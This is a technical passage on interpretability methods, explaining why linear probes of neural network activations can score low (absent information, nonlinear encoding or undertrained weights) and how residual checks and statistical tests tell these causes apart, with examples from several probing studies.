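An artificial network with two activation coordinates can produce each failure in pure form. Let a₁ and a₂ be independent Gaussian variables with mean zero, where a₁ has variance 1 and a₂ has variance 0.01. Consider three targets, each with mean zero and variance 1:

- The noise target is a random variable independent of both coordinates.
- The squared target is (a₁² − 1)/√2.
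- The faint target is a₂/0.1.

We fit a ridge probe to each target with λ/n = 1, using enough examples that sampling error is negligible. By the earlier formula, the weight on a coordinate is its covariance with the target divided by (its variance + 1). The noise target has zero covariance with both coordinates, and so does the squared target, like the earlier target a². Both probes therefore have zero weights.

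The faint target has a covariance of 0.1 with a₂, so the probe gives a₂ a weight of 0.1/1.01, or about 0.099. It would need a weight of 10 to read the target correctly. Its prediction is therefore only about 1% of the target's value, and its mean squared error is (1 − 0.0099)², or about 0.98. With the same penalty, a probe for a₁ itself would still have reached an R² of 0.75.

| Target | Absent part | Nonlinear part | Unlearned part | R² | What the residual correlates with |
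|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | nothing |
| Squared | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | a₁², with correlation 1 |
| Faint | 0 | 0 | 0.98 | 0.02 | a₂, with correlation 1 |

The three R² values are almost the same, although the activations completely determine two of the targets and carry no information about the third. The residuals are very different. For the faint target, the residual is 0.99 times the target, so it is perfectly correlated with a₂. Its covariance with a₂ is only 0.099, but because the variance of a₂ is just 0.01, this covariance accounts for the entire unlearned part (0.099²/0.01 ≈ 0.98). A researcher should therefore look at correlations, or at qᵀΣ⁻¹q, rather than at raw covariances.

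The linear check does not distinguish the noise target from the squared target. Both have mean zero, variance 1 and zero covariance with each coordinate, and the population weights of a squared-loss probe depend on no other property of the target. The best linear estimate is therefore the same constant for both, with or without a penalty, and both residuals are uncorrelated with the activations. More data would not help, because these quantities are equal in the population. Telling the targets apart requires a statistic other than the means and covariances of the target and activations, such as the correlation of the residual with a₁².

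### Which check comes first

The faint target also shows why the linear check should come before the nonlinear one. Suppose a researcher starts with the nonlinear check and trains a neural network to predict the residual. The network succeeds because it can also represent linear functions such as a₂/0.1, and the researcher wrongly reports a nonlinear encoding. If the linear check comes first, it detects the residual's correlation with a₂. Refitting without the penalty then gives a weight of 10 and an R² of 1.

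The checks below all use held-out data.

| Check | Result | What follows | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | The residual correlates with the activations | Some other linear formula predicts better | Refit the probe and repeat the linear check |
| Linear | No correlation | The unlearned part is close to zero | Run the nonlinear check |
| Nonlinear | Some function of the activations predicts the residual | At least part of the encoding is nonlinear | Add that function to the predictor and examine what is left |
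| Nonlinear | No function tried predicts it | The rest is absent, or encoded in a way that the functions tried cannot capture | Consider absence |

The linear check can fail even when the activations don't carry the concept. Suppose the target is pure noise with variance 1, and an unpenalised probe has 4,096 coordinates and 6,400 training examples, as in the birth-year experiment. By the earlier formula, its error on new data is about 1/(1 − 0.64), or 2.78. The absent part is 1 and the unlearned part is 1.78, even though there was nothing to learn. The residual correlates with the activations because it includes the probe's useless predictions. The best refit in this case is a constant. The researcher has found an unlearned direction only if the refitted probe beats a constant on new data.

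The nonlinear check depends heavily on the choice of functions. Ding describes the standard practice of plotting residuals against each input when there are few inputs, and against the predicted value when there are many. Activations have thousands of coordinates, but plotting against the predicted value does not work here because a failed probe's predictions may hardly vary. For the squared target they are constant, so the points form a vertical line and the curve in a₁ is invisible.

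Absence comes last because predictors can only give an upper bound on it. The conditional mean has the lowest possible error, which is the absent part, so any other predictor's error is at least as large. Only finding a better predictor lowers this bound.

A probe's low score can have several causes, and the score alone does not distinguish them. *Before the Choice* (Sion, 2026) tested whether a language model's activations, recorded before it answers, encode the path that follows from an option it does not choose. A preregistered probe had a paired accuracy of 0.020 on the sealed test set, while a baseline that used the text and the model's choice reached 0.195. The text and choice therefore held some information that the probe did not extract from the activations. The probe was low-rank, so it could use only a few directions and may have missed the relevant ones. The encoding may also have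 been nonlinear, or the activations at that point may not have kept the information.

Sion does not conclude that the representation is absent, because he holds that a failed detection rules out only what the tested instrument could have found in the tested population. He draws the same line in a later experiment, which passed its positive controls but had an accuracy of 0.521, where guessing would give 0.5 (p = 0.18).

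### Mixed failures

Real targets are unlikely to fall into a single row of the two-coordinate table. Suppose the target is a weighted sum of the three earlier ones:

T = √0.5 × (squared target) + √0.4 × (faint target) + √0.1 × (noise target).

The components are uncorrelated, so T has variance 1. A ridge probe with λ/n = 1 recovers almost nothing of the faint component and nothing of the others. Its error consists of an absent part of 0.10, a nonlinear part of 0.50 and an unlearned part of 0.39, so its R² is about 0.01. The residual correlates with a₂ at 0.63 and with a₁² at 0.71.

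The residual is correlated with a₂, so the researcher follows the decision table and refits without the penalty, which raises R² to 0.40. The new residual is uncorrelated with both coordinates, but its correlation with a₁² has risen to 0.91 because other sources now contribute less to the residual. Adding a₁² as an input to the predictor raises R² to 0.90. The remaining 0.10 of the target's variance is noise that no function of the activations can predict.

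Stopping after the refit would have missed the largest component. A linear formula can explain 0.40 of the variance, so it would also have been a mistake to attribute to nonlinearity the whole gap between the original probe's R² of 0.01 and the 0.90 that a well-trained neural network would reach.

The same question arises in *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026), which describes probes that predict whether a language model will answer correctly from its activations before it begins to answer. The paper compares linear probes with small neural networks by AUC, the probability that a probe ranks a random positive example above a random negative one. For OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS-20B at its high reasoning setting, the linear probe had an AUC of 0.64 and the neural network 0.76. The paper proposes that reasoning makes the signal nonlinear. That may be right, but a missed linear direction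 could produce the same gap, and the linear probe also had no constant term. We cannot divide an AUC into parts as we can a squared error, but a linear check on the residuals of the 0.64 probe would show whether a better linear probe was available. When the target was how difficult questions are for humans, the two kinds of probe did about equally well, which suggests that neither nonlinearity nor a missed direction mattered much there.

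### The same model on different inputs

Each part of the split is an average over a population of inputs, so changing the dataset can change the diagnosis even if the network stays the same.

Hai and Li begin with an auditor who probes a language model for gender. On sentence pairs such as "He is a doctor" and "She is a doctor", the probe has an AUC of 1.0. On a realistic corpus where about seven in ten sentences mention no demographic attribute, the AUC is 0.70. On a set of 100 sentences with even fewer such mentions, it is 0.55, which is statistically indistinguishable from guessing.

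In their mathematical model, a fraction α of the texts carry a gender marker, and the activations for the others are unrelated to the label. If the marked texts form two well-separated clusters, the highest AUC that any predictor can reach, linear or not, is 1 − (1 − α)²/2, which is about 0.755 for α = 0.3. In terms of squared error, the label is predictable for 30% of the texts and can only be guessed at chance for the rest, so the absent share is about 0.7. The score is low because most of the texts contain no gender marker, so it isn't evidence that the model represents gender weakly.

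The nonlinear part can change just as much. Ding considers an outcome equal to x² plus noise. The best linear estimate has a slope of 0 when x is spread evenly between −1 and 1, but a slope of 1 when the range is 0 to 1. Similarly, if the dataset contained only inputs with positive a₁, the best linear estimate of the squared target would have an R² of 0.88 instead of 0, because a parabola is close to a straight line on one side of its minimum. Buja and colleagues make the general point that a linear formula fits better over a narrow range of inputs than over a wide one. A probe can therefore succeed on a narrow dataset and fail on a broader one, even though the network encodes the concept the same way in both.

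### Why training residuals are no evidence

It is easy to mistakenly run the linear check on the probe's own training examples, where an unpenalised least-squares probe with a constant always passes, even with shuffled labels.

Ding derives this algebraically, without assuming anything about where the data came from. The fit is a projection of the n target values, so the training residuals are perpendicular to the n values of every coordinate. In the two-coordinate example, unpenalised probes for the noise target and the squared target would both pass on the training data, with a correlation of exactly zero.

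Training R² can also mislead. Ding reports a simulation in which the statistician David Freedman fit 50 coefficients to 100 examples with a target of pure noise, and the training R² was near 0.5. In theory, the average training R² for a noise target is the number of coordinates divided by n − 1, where n is the number of examples. With 4,096 coordinates and 6,400 examples, a probe fit to noise would therefore have a training R² of about 0.64 and training residuals perfectly uncorrelated with the coordinates. On new data, its R² would be about −1.78.

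The three-part split explains the gap. Its derivation treats the probe as a fixed function, but the probe depends on the training targets. Because the probe has partly fitted the noise in those targets, the cross term between T − m and ℓ − p is not zero on the training examples. For a noise target with variance 1, the absent part contributes 1 to the training error, the unlearned part contributes d/n, and the cross term subtracts 2d/n, which leaves 1 − d/n. On new data the cross term vanishes, so the probe's mistaken weights raise the error above 1.

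Buja and colleagues point out that the residual of the true best linear estimate is uncorrelated with the inputs in the population, but generally not in a finite sample. So on a held-out sample, even a perfect linear probe's residuals will have small chance correlations with the inputs, and a correlation of exactly zero is a sign that the probe was fitted to that sample.

Looking at the shape of the training residuals does not avoid the problem. Buja and colleagues cite results by Enno Mammen which imply that, in fits with many inputs, the residuals tend to follow the distribution the model assumes, whatever the true errors look like.

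By contrast, a ridge probe's penalty makes it fail the linear check on its training data even if the labels are random.

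## First check: is the residual still correlated with the activations?

To run the linear residual check, a researcher regresses a probe's held-out residuals on the activations. This regression can overfit just as the probe did, so the held-out examples need a split of their own. The procedure has five steps:

1. Compute the probe's residuals on the held-out examples. Test whether their average is zero, since a nonzero average points to a wrong constant b, and then subtract it.
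2. Divide the held-out examples into, say, five folds. For each fold, fit a ridge regression of the residual on the activations in the other four, and use it to predict the residuals in the fold left out. Statisticians call this cross-fitting.
3. Calculate the R² of these predictions.
4. Shuffle the residuals among the examples and repeat steps 2 and 3 a few hundred times. The R² values that result form a permutation null, the range that chance alone produces.
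5. If the real R² lies above this range, refit the probe in closed form and see whether its score recovers on a test set that none of the earlier steps used.

The same steps work for a logistic probe, with a logistic regression run to convergence as the refit.

Adding the predicted residual to the probe's output gives another linear probe, which cannot on average have a lower squared error than the best linear estimate ℓ. The drop in squared error is therefore a conservative estimate of the unlearned part. It is worth reporting alongside the permutation test, which can be slightly off when the residual's spread varies with the activations, because shuffling removes every relation between the two, including that one. Examples with a common source, such as recordings from one patient, should stay in the same fold. Otherwise the regression can predict the residual from features that merely identify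 the patient.

The penalty in step 2 is important because, without it, the correction just replaces the old probe with a new one fitted to the held-out examples. Since p is itself linear, an unpenalised regression of T − p on the activations leads to the same corrected probe as regressing T on them. For example, the unpenalised birth-year probe had a held-out error of 0.38, of which the unlearned part was 0.24. Regressing its residuals on the activations from 6,400 fresh prompts, again without a penalty, would produce another probe with an error of about 0.39. R² would be slightly negative, and the check would miss most of the error.

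Applying only half the correction averages two probes with independent sampling errors. This halves the unlearned part, so the error falls to 0.14 + 0.12 = 0.26 and R² rises to about 0.3. A ridge penalty shrinks the correction in a similar way. Pooling the old and new prompts is better for the refit in step 5. With 12,800 prompts, d/n is 0.32 and the expected error is 0.14/0.68, or about 0.21.

### One test instead of thousands

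If we test the residual's correlation with each of 4,096 activation coordinates separately at a 5% significance level, about 205 of the correlations would look significant even if the probe were perfect. With 1,600 held-out examples, a chance correlation has a standard deviation of about 1/√1600 = 0.025, and the largest of 4,096 independent ones would be around 0.09.

Raising the threshold to about 0.11, the usual correction for this many tests, can make the check miss real correlation that is spread across many coordinates. Suppose the coordinates are uncorrelated with each other and each has a true correlation of 0.01 with the residual. Each correlation is far below the threshold and less than half the chance standard deviation, but together the coordinates explain 4,096 × 0.01² = 41% of the residual's variance. A joint regression can detect this. If fitted to 1,280 examples with a suitable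 penalty, it would explain about 5% of the variance in the remaining examples, whereas shuffled residuals would give values near zero or below.

The coordinates of real activations are correlated with each other, so a single missed direction can also make thousands of them correlate with the residual. The number of coordinates that correlate significantly with the residual is therefore a poor measure of how much the probe missed.

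Once a probe has failed the check, its training residuals help to identify the cause.

| Cause | Residual on the training examples | Residual on held-out examples | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training stopped early | Correlated, mainly along low-variance directions | Correlated along the same directions | Solve for the weights directly |
| Ridge penalty | Cross-covariance equals (λ/n)w | Correlated, noticeably so if the penalty is too large | Choose the penalty on validation data |
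| Too few examples, no penalty | Uncorrelated | Correlated a little along every direction | Add examples or a penalty |
| Changed distribution | Uncorrelated | Correlated only on the new data | Refit on the new data |

### Training that stopped too soon

Gradient descent leaves a trace that we can derive exactly. Let q_t be the cross-covariance of the residual with the activations after t steps, so q_t = c − Σw_t. Each step of size η on half the mean squared error changes the weights by ηq_t. The next cross-covariance is therefore

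q_{t+1} = c − Σ(w_t + ηq_t) = (I − ηΣ)q_t.

Starting from zero weights, where the cross-covariance is c, this gives

q_t = (I − ηΣ)^t c.

Peng and colleagues give the matching recursion for the weights of a ridge probe. Along a principal direction with variance s, each step of size η multiplies the remaining covariance by 1 − ηs. The table shows what remains when η = 1.

| Variance of the direction | After 10 steps | After 100 steps | After 1,000 steps |
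|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 35% | under 0.01% | about 0 |
| 0.01 | 90% | 37% | under 0.01% |
| 0.001 | 99% | 90% | 37% |

If the target is proportional to a coordinate with variance 0.01, the probe's R² is 0.18 after 10 steps and 0.87 after 100. At both points the residual is perfectly correlated with the coordinate. A larger step size would help, but the largest variance limits how large it can be, so one high-variance direction can slow learning along all the others.

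A network does not generally have to encode a concept in a high-variance direction. *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* describes a simulation in which a network learned to output the variables underlying its input. Without a penalty on the network's output weights, a probe could recover the variables well, but much of the activations' variance was unrelated to them. Penalising large output weights discouraged low-variance encodings, and the variables accounted for most of the variance only with this penalty.

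Johny and Sankoorikal (2026) document a severe case of undertraining in *Large Reported CHB-MIT Adaptation Gains Disappear with Pretrained Encoders and Matched Probes*. They trained probes to detect epileptic seizures from the activations of BIOT, a network pretrained on electroencephalograms (EEGs, recordings of the brain's electrical activity). Their standard recipe was 10 passes through the data at a fixed initial learning rate. A linear probe trained this way on the raw activations had an AUC of 0.550, barely better than guessing. The same recipe reached 0.791 on standardised activations, and a logistic regression reached 0.840. BIOT's weights were the same throughout, so a researcher who stopped at the first score would have wrongly concluded that the network contained almost no information about seizures.

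They compared scores and did not examine residuals, but the training records suggest that many probes were still improving when training ended. In 58 of 90 fits on raw activations, the last pass through the data was the best.

The scale of the activations also distorted comparisons between networks. Johny and Sankoorikal ran the same probes on a copy of BIOT with random weights, whose activations had standard deviations 3.5 to 11 times larger. Their variances were therefore 12 to 120 times larger, which would make plain gradient descent correspondingly faster. The probes were trained with AdamW, which adapts its steps to each weight and so reduces the effect of scale without removing it. With the short recipe, the random network reached an AUC of 0.901, so pretraining seemed to have lowered the AUC by 0.35. With logistic regression, the gap was 0.05. Even that gap may be a quirk of the two-patient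 test set, since the random network's advantage disappeared when Johny and Sankoorikal rotated the held-out patients.

They mainly wanted to reproduce Dani and Liebe's reported large gains from adapting the last block of such networks to unlabelled EEGs. On a second dataset, Siena, adaptation raised the short recipe's AUC by 9.2 points. When Johny and Sankoorikal gave the probes on both versions of the network the same search over 30 training configurations, the gain fell to 1.7 points, and its adjusted confidence interval included zero. Adapting the network to random noise had produced 7.6 of the original 9.2 points. Noise contains no information about seizures, so most of the apparent gain seems to have come from activations that were easier to train on.

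Theodoridis, Mohandas and colleagues guarded against this problem in *Probing Visual Concepts in Lightweight Vision-Language Models for Automated Driving* (2026). They used simulated traffic scenes to probe small vision-language models and found that the variances of activation coordinates differed substantially between layers. A probe trained on the raw activations might therefore do badly at one layer only because it trained more slowly there. They standardised the activations with the training set's means and standard deviations, tried learning rates from 0.0001 to 0.5, and kept the one with the best validation accuracy. They point out that standardising does not affect whether a linear boundary can separate two classes, only how easily training finds it.

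### Penalties and scarce examples

For a ridge probe, the cross-covariance on the training data should be (λ/n)w, not zero. The difference between the actual cross-covariance and (λ/n)w is proportional to the gradient of the penalised loss, so if this difference is not close to zero, the optimiser has not converged.

Johny and Sankoorikal used this kind of test for a set of penalised logistic regressions. They required every component of the gradient to be below 0.00001, and all 840 fits passed. In their search over training configurations, 864 of the 1,010 selected probes had a setting at the edge of the range searched, and 428 used the largest learning rate available, so a wider search might have found better probes.

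A probe's training can converge even when the penalty is poorly chosen. *RAPTOR* (Gao, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) measures how much the choice matters. Its method standardises the activations, fits a logistic regression with a ridge penalty, chooses the penalty by validation accuracy, and refits on the training and validation data together. The paper compares this method with the same procedure at a fixed, small penalty, using six language models with 3 to 70 billion parameters and six datasets of yes-or-no concepts.

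Tuning the penalty raised accuracy by 3.5 percentage points on average across layers and by 3.1 points at the best layer. The gain varied widely between concepts. On Llama-3.1-8B, best-layer accuracy for hate speech rose from 69.8% to 77.0%, while for statements about cities it fell from 99.8% to 99.5%. Without tuning, one concept can therefore look much more weakly encoded than another partly because of the penalty.

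Scarce examples also make the probe's direction unstable. Gao and colleagues removed a random 20% of the labelled examples, refitted the probe, and repeated this 20 times. The typical cosine between the resulting directions was 0.90 with the chosen penalty and 0.81 with the fixed one. In their theory, a fitted direction has a component of length α along the true direction and a random perpendicular component of length σ. Two probes trained on independent samples then have a cosine of about

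α²/(α² + σ²).

The 20 samples overlapped heavily, so the probes shared some of their random error, and independent samples would have given lower cosines.

The same theory predicts how accuracy depends on n/d, the number of examples per coordinate. Gao and colleagues varied the number of examples in 12 combinations of model, dataset and layer. At the best penalty for each combination, the median rank correlation between predicted and actual accuracy was 0.86. A researcher can run a version of this experiment on any failed probe. If accuracy is still rising as the number of examples grows, the probe has not yet reached the best linear estimate.

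When d/n is small, sampling error contributes about σ²/n to the unlearned part along each principal direction, whatever the direction's variance, where σ² is again the error of ℓ. Early stopping and ridge penalties instead contribute most along low-variance directions that carry information about the target. Calculating each direction's contribution can therefore help tell these causes apart. The contribution is the square of the held-out residual's covariance with the activations along that direction, divided by the activations' variance along it.

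If refitting the probe restores its score, then a linear formula can predict the target. Some of the directions the formula uses may still have no effect on the model's output, as Emneby and colleagues show.

### New inputs, old weights

A probe can pass the check on held-out data from its training distribution and fail it elsewhere. Lyngbaek and Kristensen-McLachlan (2026), in *Multilingual Embedding Probes Fail to Generalize Across Learner Corpora*, trained probes to grade language learners' essays on a five-level scale. They used 6,049 essays from nine corpora in seven languages, and activations from seven models that convert text into vectors. They measured agreement with the true grades by quadratic weighted kappa, which counts large errors more heavily and is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance.

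When the test essays came from the same mixture of corpora as the training essays, the probes' average kappa was 0.587. When the test essays came from a corpus left out of training, it was 0.379. Predictions from three surface features (essay length, sentence length and word length) had average kappas of 0.446 and 0.336 in the same two tests, so the probes' advantage over them shrank from 0.141 to 0.043.

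More flexible probes did not solve the problem. For the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 embedding model, a linear regression fell from 0.672 to 0.404 at its best layer and a neural network from 0.720 to 0.464. Plots show that some of the linear probe's predictions fall outside the grading scale even on familiar corpora, and many more do on unfamiliar ones. Large weights along low-variance directions can cause this. If a direction has a weight of 10, a shift of 0.2 in its average moves every prediction by two grades.

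Lyngbaek and Kristensen-McLachlan attribute the failure to properties of the corpora, such as language and essay topic, that correlate with grade. The label counts they report make this plausible. Only two of the 806 Italian essays are above the middle level, compared with 373 of 488 essays in one of the English corpora. The corpus alone would explain about 17% of the variance in grades. A probe can learn to use this correlation, but it no longer works on an unfamiliar corpus.

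Refitting the probe separately within each corpus would show whether it failed because of the new activations or its old weights. The researcher can refit in stages. Correcting the average residual changes only the constant. Regressing the residual on the probe's own prediction also corrects the scale. If either is enough, the probe's direction was sound. Otherwise, the researcher regresses the residual on all the activations. If that also fails despite plenty of examples, the new activations contain little more linear information than the old probe already extracts.

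The in-distribution scores suggest that the weights were at fault, since probes trained on some essays from every corpus did much better. This evidence is not conclusive, because some of the improvement may come from detecting which corpus an essay belongs to.

### Features that happen to correlate

Even the best linear estimate can rely on the wrong feature. Suppose the target T and an irrelevant attribute A both have mean 0 and variance 1, with a correlation of 0.8 in the training data. The first activation is T plus independent noise of variance 1, and the second is A. The normal equations give weights of 0.26 and 0.59, so the probe depends mainly on A. Its R² is 0.74.

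If the target and the attribute are uncorrelated in new data, the original probe's R² falls to 0.04, and its residual has a correlation of −0.60 with the attribute's coordinate. Refitting gives weights of 0.5 and 0 and an R² of 0.5. The original probe would have passed the linear check on the training distribution because it was the best linear estimate there, so the problem can be exposed only by data in which the target and the attribute are less correlated.

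A harder case arises if networks also encode combinations of features, such as the exclusive or (XOR) of two yes-or-no features, which is true when exactly one of them is true. If we code the features A and B as 1 and −1, their product AB carries the same information as the XOR. Suppose one activation is A and another is r·AB, where r sets the size of the second, and we train a probe for A on data where B is always 1. In that data the second activation is just rA, so both activations predict the target perfectly. Training with a vanishing ridge penalty gives the smallest weights that fit perfectly, which are 1/(1 + r²) and r/(1 + r²).

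When B changes to −1, the second activation reverses its sign and the prediction becomes

A(1 − r²)/(1 + r²).

If r = 1, the two contributions cancel and the probe predicts 0 for every input. B did not vary during training, so the researcher could not have found a correlation between A and B in the training data. The residual was also zero on that data, so the linear check could not have detected the problem. Taken literally, the argument implies that a probe should stop working whenever some unrelated property of the inputs changes, but many probes transfer better than that.

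One possible explanation is that networks encode XORs more weakly than the features themselves. In Llama-2-13B, a linear probe can read the XOR of two unrelated properties of a statement, such as whether it begins with "Alice:" and whether it contains the word "not", but the XOR direction has less variance than the directions for the two properties. With r = 0.5, the prediction is 0.6A, which always has the correct sign. Standardising the activations would remove this protection, because it gives both coordinates the same variance, which is equivalent to setting r to 1. The reliable remedy is to train on data in which B varies.

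High variance doesn't help the probe when the misleading feature is the one that has it. Holstege and colleagues derive a formula showing that the ridge penalty for using a direction with variance 25 is 1/25 of the penalty for using one with variance 1. If an irrelevant attribute lies along the first direction and the concept lies along the second, a penalised probe will lean towards the attribute even more than ℓ does.

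They tested whitening as a remedy on three standard benchmarks. Bird type correlates with the photograph's background in Waterbirds, hair colour correlates with gender in CelebA, and whether one sentence contradicts another correlates with the presence of a negation word in MultiNLI. They fitted penalised logistic regressions to the last layer of an image classifier or of BERT, and measured worst-group accuracy, which is the probe's lowest accuracy on any combination of label and attribute.

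On Waterbirds, whitening raised worst-group accuracy by 13.5 points over raw activations and by 23.6 points over standardised ones, so standardisation had lowered it by about 10 points. Whitening also helped on CelebA, but it had no significant effect on MultiNLI, where Holstege and colleagues suggest that negation may not be a high-variance feature and may be partly relevant to the answer.

Whitening removes only the extra weight that the penalty puts on the attribute. In the paper's synthetic example, the concept's own coordinate was almost free of noise, so the best linear estimate hardly used the attribute. In the example above, with noise of variance 1, the weight of 0.59 on the attribute was already optimal for the training data, so whitening would not change it.

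### Activations with nothing to recover

The linear check examines one activation vector, from one layer and position. If that vector contains no information about the target, the best linear estimate is a constant, and a probe that predicts that constant passes the check. The concept may still be present elsewhere in the network. For example, activations in a left-to-right language model depend only on the current and earlier tokens, so a probe for Karl Popper's birth year has no information to use at a token before his name unless earlier text identifies him.

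Whether a linear probe succeeds also depends on the layer. Theodoridis and colleagues used linear probes to detect whether an image contained a pedestrian. Accuracy was at chance in the first layers and nearly perfect from the middle of the image-processing component onwards. As in Alain and Bengio's image classifier, the first layers already contained the information, but in a form that linear probes could not decode.

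Compressing the activations before probing can remove information. An image model produces one vector for each image patch, and Theodoridis and colleagues averaged these into a single vector, which does not record where each patch was. A probe that fails to read a pedestrian's direction of travel from this average might still succeed with the separate patches. Theodoridis and colleagues therefore also averaged the left and right sides of the image separately and gave the probe both vectors. The probe could then read spatial concepts in some cases, especially for nearby objects.

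Probing the wrong site does not always mean the information is lost. Johny and Sankoorikal found that code released by Dani and Liebe probed CBraMod, another EEG network, after a final linear layer that reconstructs the input. The code also left dropout on, which randomly sets some activations to zero. A linear probe in this setup had an AUC of 0.654. Turning dropout off raised the AUC to 0.833, and also moving the probe to just before the final layer raised it to 0.920.

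The final layer is nearly singular. It shrinks 78 of 200 directions to less than 1% of the scale of the largest, and those 78 carry 67.5% of the variance in the activations it receives. In exact arithmetic the layer is still invertible, so the best linear estimate is equally good before and after it. With dropout off, the shortfall at the later site therefore seems to come from faint directions that the probe did not learn, which the linear check can detect. Averaging over patches, however, is not invertible, so refitting the probe on the averaged vector cannot restore the information that averaging removed.

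## Second check: can nonlinear functions of the activations predict the residual?

Once a probe passes the linear check, its residual is close to T − ℓ(a). This is the sum of T − m(a), whose average no function of the activations can predict, and m(a) − ℓ(a), which is itself a nonlinear function of the activations. The nonlinear residual check looks for the second component. It uses the same cross-fitting and shuffling as the linear check, but with a more flexible learner and an extra step:

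1. Cross-fit a nonlinear learner, such as a small neural network, to the held-out residuals.
2. Regress the learner's predictions on the activations and keep only the part that this regression does not explain.
3. Calculate the correlation between that part and the residuals. Its square is the share of the residual's variance that the nonlinear part of the prediction explains.
4. Compare this correlation with the ones that shuffled residuals produce.

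Step 2 is necessary because sampling error leaves a small linear remainder in any probe's residual, and a flexible learner can find it. Let h be the part of the prediction that step 2 keeps. Its average product with the residual is

E[(T − p)h] = E[(T − m)h] + E[(m − ℓ)h] + E[(ℓ − p)h].

The first term is zero for every function of the activations. The third term is zero because ℓ − p is linear and h is uncorrelated with every linear function. Any remaining correlation must come from m − ℓ, the nonlinear part.

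Janková, Shah and colleagues (2019) introduced this step in *Goodness-of-fit testing in high-dimensional generalized linear models* for models such as logistic regression with more variables than examples. With so many variables, an unpenalised regression would fit the learner's predictions perfectly and leave nothing to test, so they use a penalised one. In probing, a researcher can instead estimate the linear part of the predictions from as much unlabelled text as the network can process, because calculating the predictions doesn't require labels.

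Their test also avoids shuffling. They train random forests or boosted trees on the residuals from one half of the data, then use them to predict the residuals in the other half. The test statistic is roughly the correlation between the predicted and actual residuals times √n, and it is approximately standard Gaussian if the original model is right. A correlation of 0.1 over 1,600 examples gives a value of 4, which would be exceeded by chance about three times in 100,000. Yet such a correlation explains only 1% of the residual's variance, so a researcher should report the effect size as well as the significance. The proof assumes that only a few variables matter, which is doubtful for a probe with 4,096 coordinates, so shuffling may still be preferable.

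### Why not just train a nonlinear probe?

Researchers more often train a nonlinear probe on the target itself and compare its R² with that of the linear probe. With unlimited data, this answers the same question. If the learner can also represent linear functions, any nonlinear probe is the linear probe plus some correction, and the best correction is the best prediction of the residual. The two R² values then determine how much of the residual's variance the learner can explain:

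R²(residual) = (R²(nonlinear) − R²(linear)) / (1 − R²(linear)).

For example, if the linear probe has an R² of 0.86 and the nonlinear probe 0.88, the learner can explain 0.02/0.14, or 14%, of the residual's variance.

With limited data, it is often better to train a nonlinear probe on the residual than on the original target, because a probe trained on the original target has to relearn the linear part. Suppose that 90% of the target's variance is linear in the activations, 5% is nonlinear and 5% is noise. Boosted trees trained on the target have to approximate a slope with many small steps. If they recover all of the nonlinear part but only four fifths of the linear part, their R² is 0.77, compared with 0.90 for the linear probe, so comparing the two scores would hide the nonlinear part. The same trees trained on the residual could explain half of its variance.

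The residual can be harder to learn than the target, though. Let a be Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1, and let T be 1 when a is positive and −1 otherwise. A decision tree with a single split predicts T perfectly. The best linear estimate of T is about 0.8a, so the residual jumps at zero and slopes on either side, and a single split explains only 36% of its variance. It is worth trying to predict both the target and the residual when doing so takes little compute.

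Comparing two probes also misleads if the linear one falls short of the best linear estimate. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (Billa, 2026) measures a "probe gap" between two ways of reading an answer from a language model's intermediate activations. One, the logit lens, applies the model's output layer directly to the activations, without any training. The other passes the activations through a small trained neural network before applying the output layer. In Google's Gemma-2-2B, the logit lens gave the right country for at most 28% of geography prompts such as "Paris is the capital of", while the neural network reached 100%.

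Billa interprets a large gap as a sign of nonlinear encoding. But the logit lens is one fixed linear formula, as Billa acknowledges, so the gap also includes any linear information that the output layer misses. A learned linear correction to the lens made answers readable two to five layers earlier, which suggests that some of the gap was linear information. A linear probe trained on the same answers would show how much of the remaining gap is nonlinear.

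### Tests from statistics and economics

Statisticians were checking the residuals of linear models for nonlinearity long before neural network probes existed. Ramsey (1969), in *Tests for Specification Errors in Classical Linear Least-Squares Regression Analysis*, introduced what economists now call the RESET test. It adds powers of the model's prediction p, such as p², p³ and p⁴, and tests whether they improve the fit. This takes only three extra functions, however many variables the model has. It works well if the target is a nonlinear function of a linear score, for example one that levels off at high values, because the linear fit then finds the right direction and the powers capture the curvature.

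A purely nonlinear encoding defeats it. The best linear estimate is then a constant, so its powers are constants too, and none of them can correlate with the residual. A real probe's output will still vary slightly, because sampling error gives it small random weights, but it varies along an arbitrary direction u. If the activations are Gaussian and whitened, the squared coordinates along two unit directions u and v have a correlation of

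(uᵀv)².

This averages 1/4,096 for a random u in 4,096 dimensions. So if the target is exactly the squared coordinate along v, the square of the probe's output will be almost useless for predicting it.

With a single input there is only one direction, so the problem largely disappears. In *Testing for neglected nonlinearity in time series models*, Lee, White and Granger (1993) simulated y = x² plus noise with a standard deviation of 1, and RESET detected the nonlinearity in 95% of samples of 200 observations. When the noise had a standard deviation of 5, RESET detected it in 66% of samples, while their own test still detected it in all of them.

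In *A Low-Dimension Portmanteau Test for Non-linearity*, Castle and Hendry (2010) compared tests for nonlinearity using between 2 and 20 inputs, of which only the first two affected the outcome. When the outcome depended on a squared term and two linear terms, and the inputs were strongly correlated, RESET detected the nonlinearity more often than any other feasible test. When they removed the linear terms, RESET did worse than their own test at every number of inputs.

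Calibration tests for logistic regression have a similar weakness. The Hosmer–Lemeshow test groups examples by predicted probability and compares the predicted and actual frequencies in each group. Janková and colleagues explain that the test can miss a quadratic effect because examples with very different inputs may have the same predicted probability. A logistic probe that outputs 0.5 for every input is perfectly calibrated if half the labels are positive, even if a nonlinear function of the activations could predict every label.

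Bierens (1990), in *A Consistent Conditional Moment Test of Functional Form*, developed a test that, given enough data, detects every kind of nonlinearity. It multiplies the residual by

exp(tᵀΦ(a)),

where Φ squeezes each coordinate into a bounded range and t is a vector of numbers, and it tests whether the product averages zero. The exponential expands into powers and products of all orders. If the average were zero for every t, the residual would be uncorrelated with every polynomial in the squeezed coordinates, and polynomials can approximate any function of them. In the earlier example where a is Gaussian and the residual is a² − 1, leaving out Φ for simplicity, the average is t²·exp(t²/2), which is positive for every t except zero.

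However, "enough data" can be an enormous amount. Suppose that the activations have 4,096 independent Gaussian coordinates with variance 1 and that the residual depends only on the square of one of them. If t has length 1 and equal entries, the correlation between the exponential and the residual is about 0.00013. You would need about 230 million examples for that correlation to be twice the standard deviation of a chance correlation.

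A better test function is one that resembles the missing pattern. Let g(a) be the conditional mean of the residual. For any function h of the activations, E[rh] = E[gh], and the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

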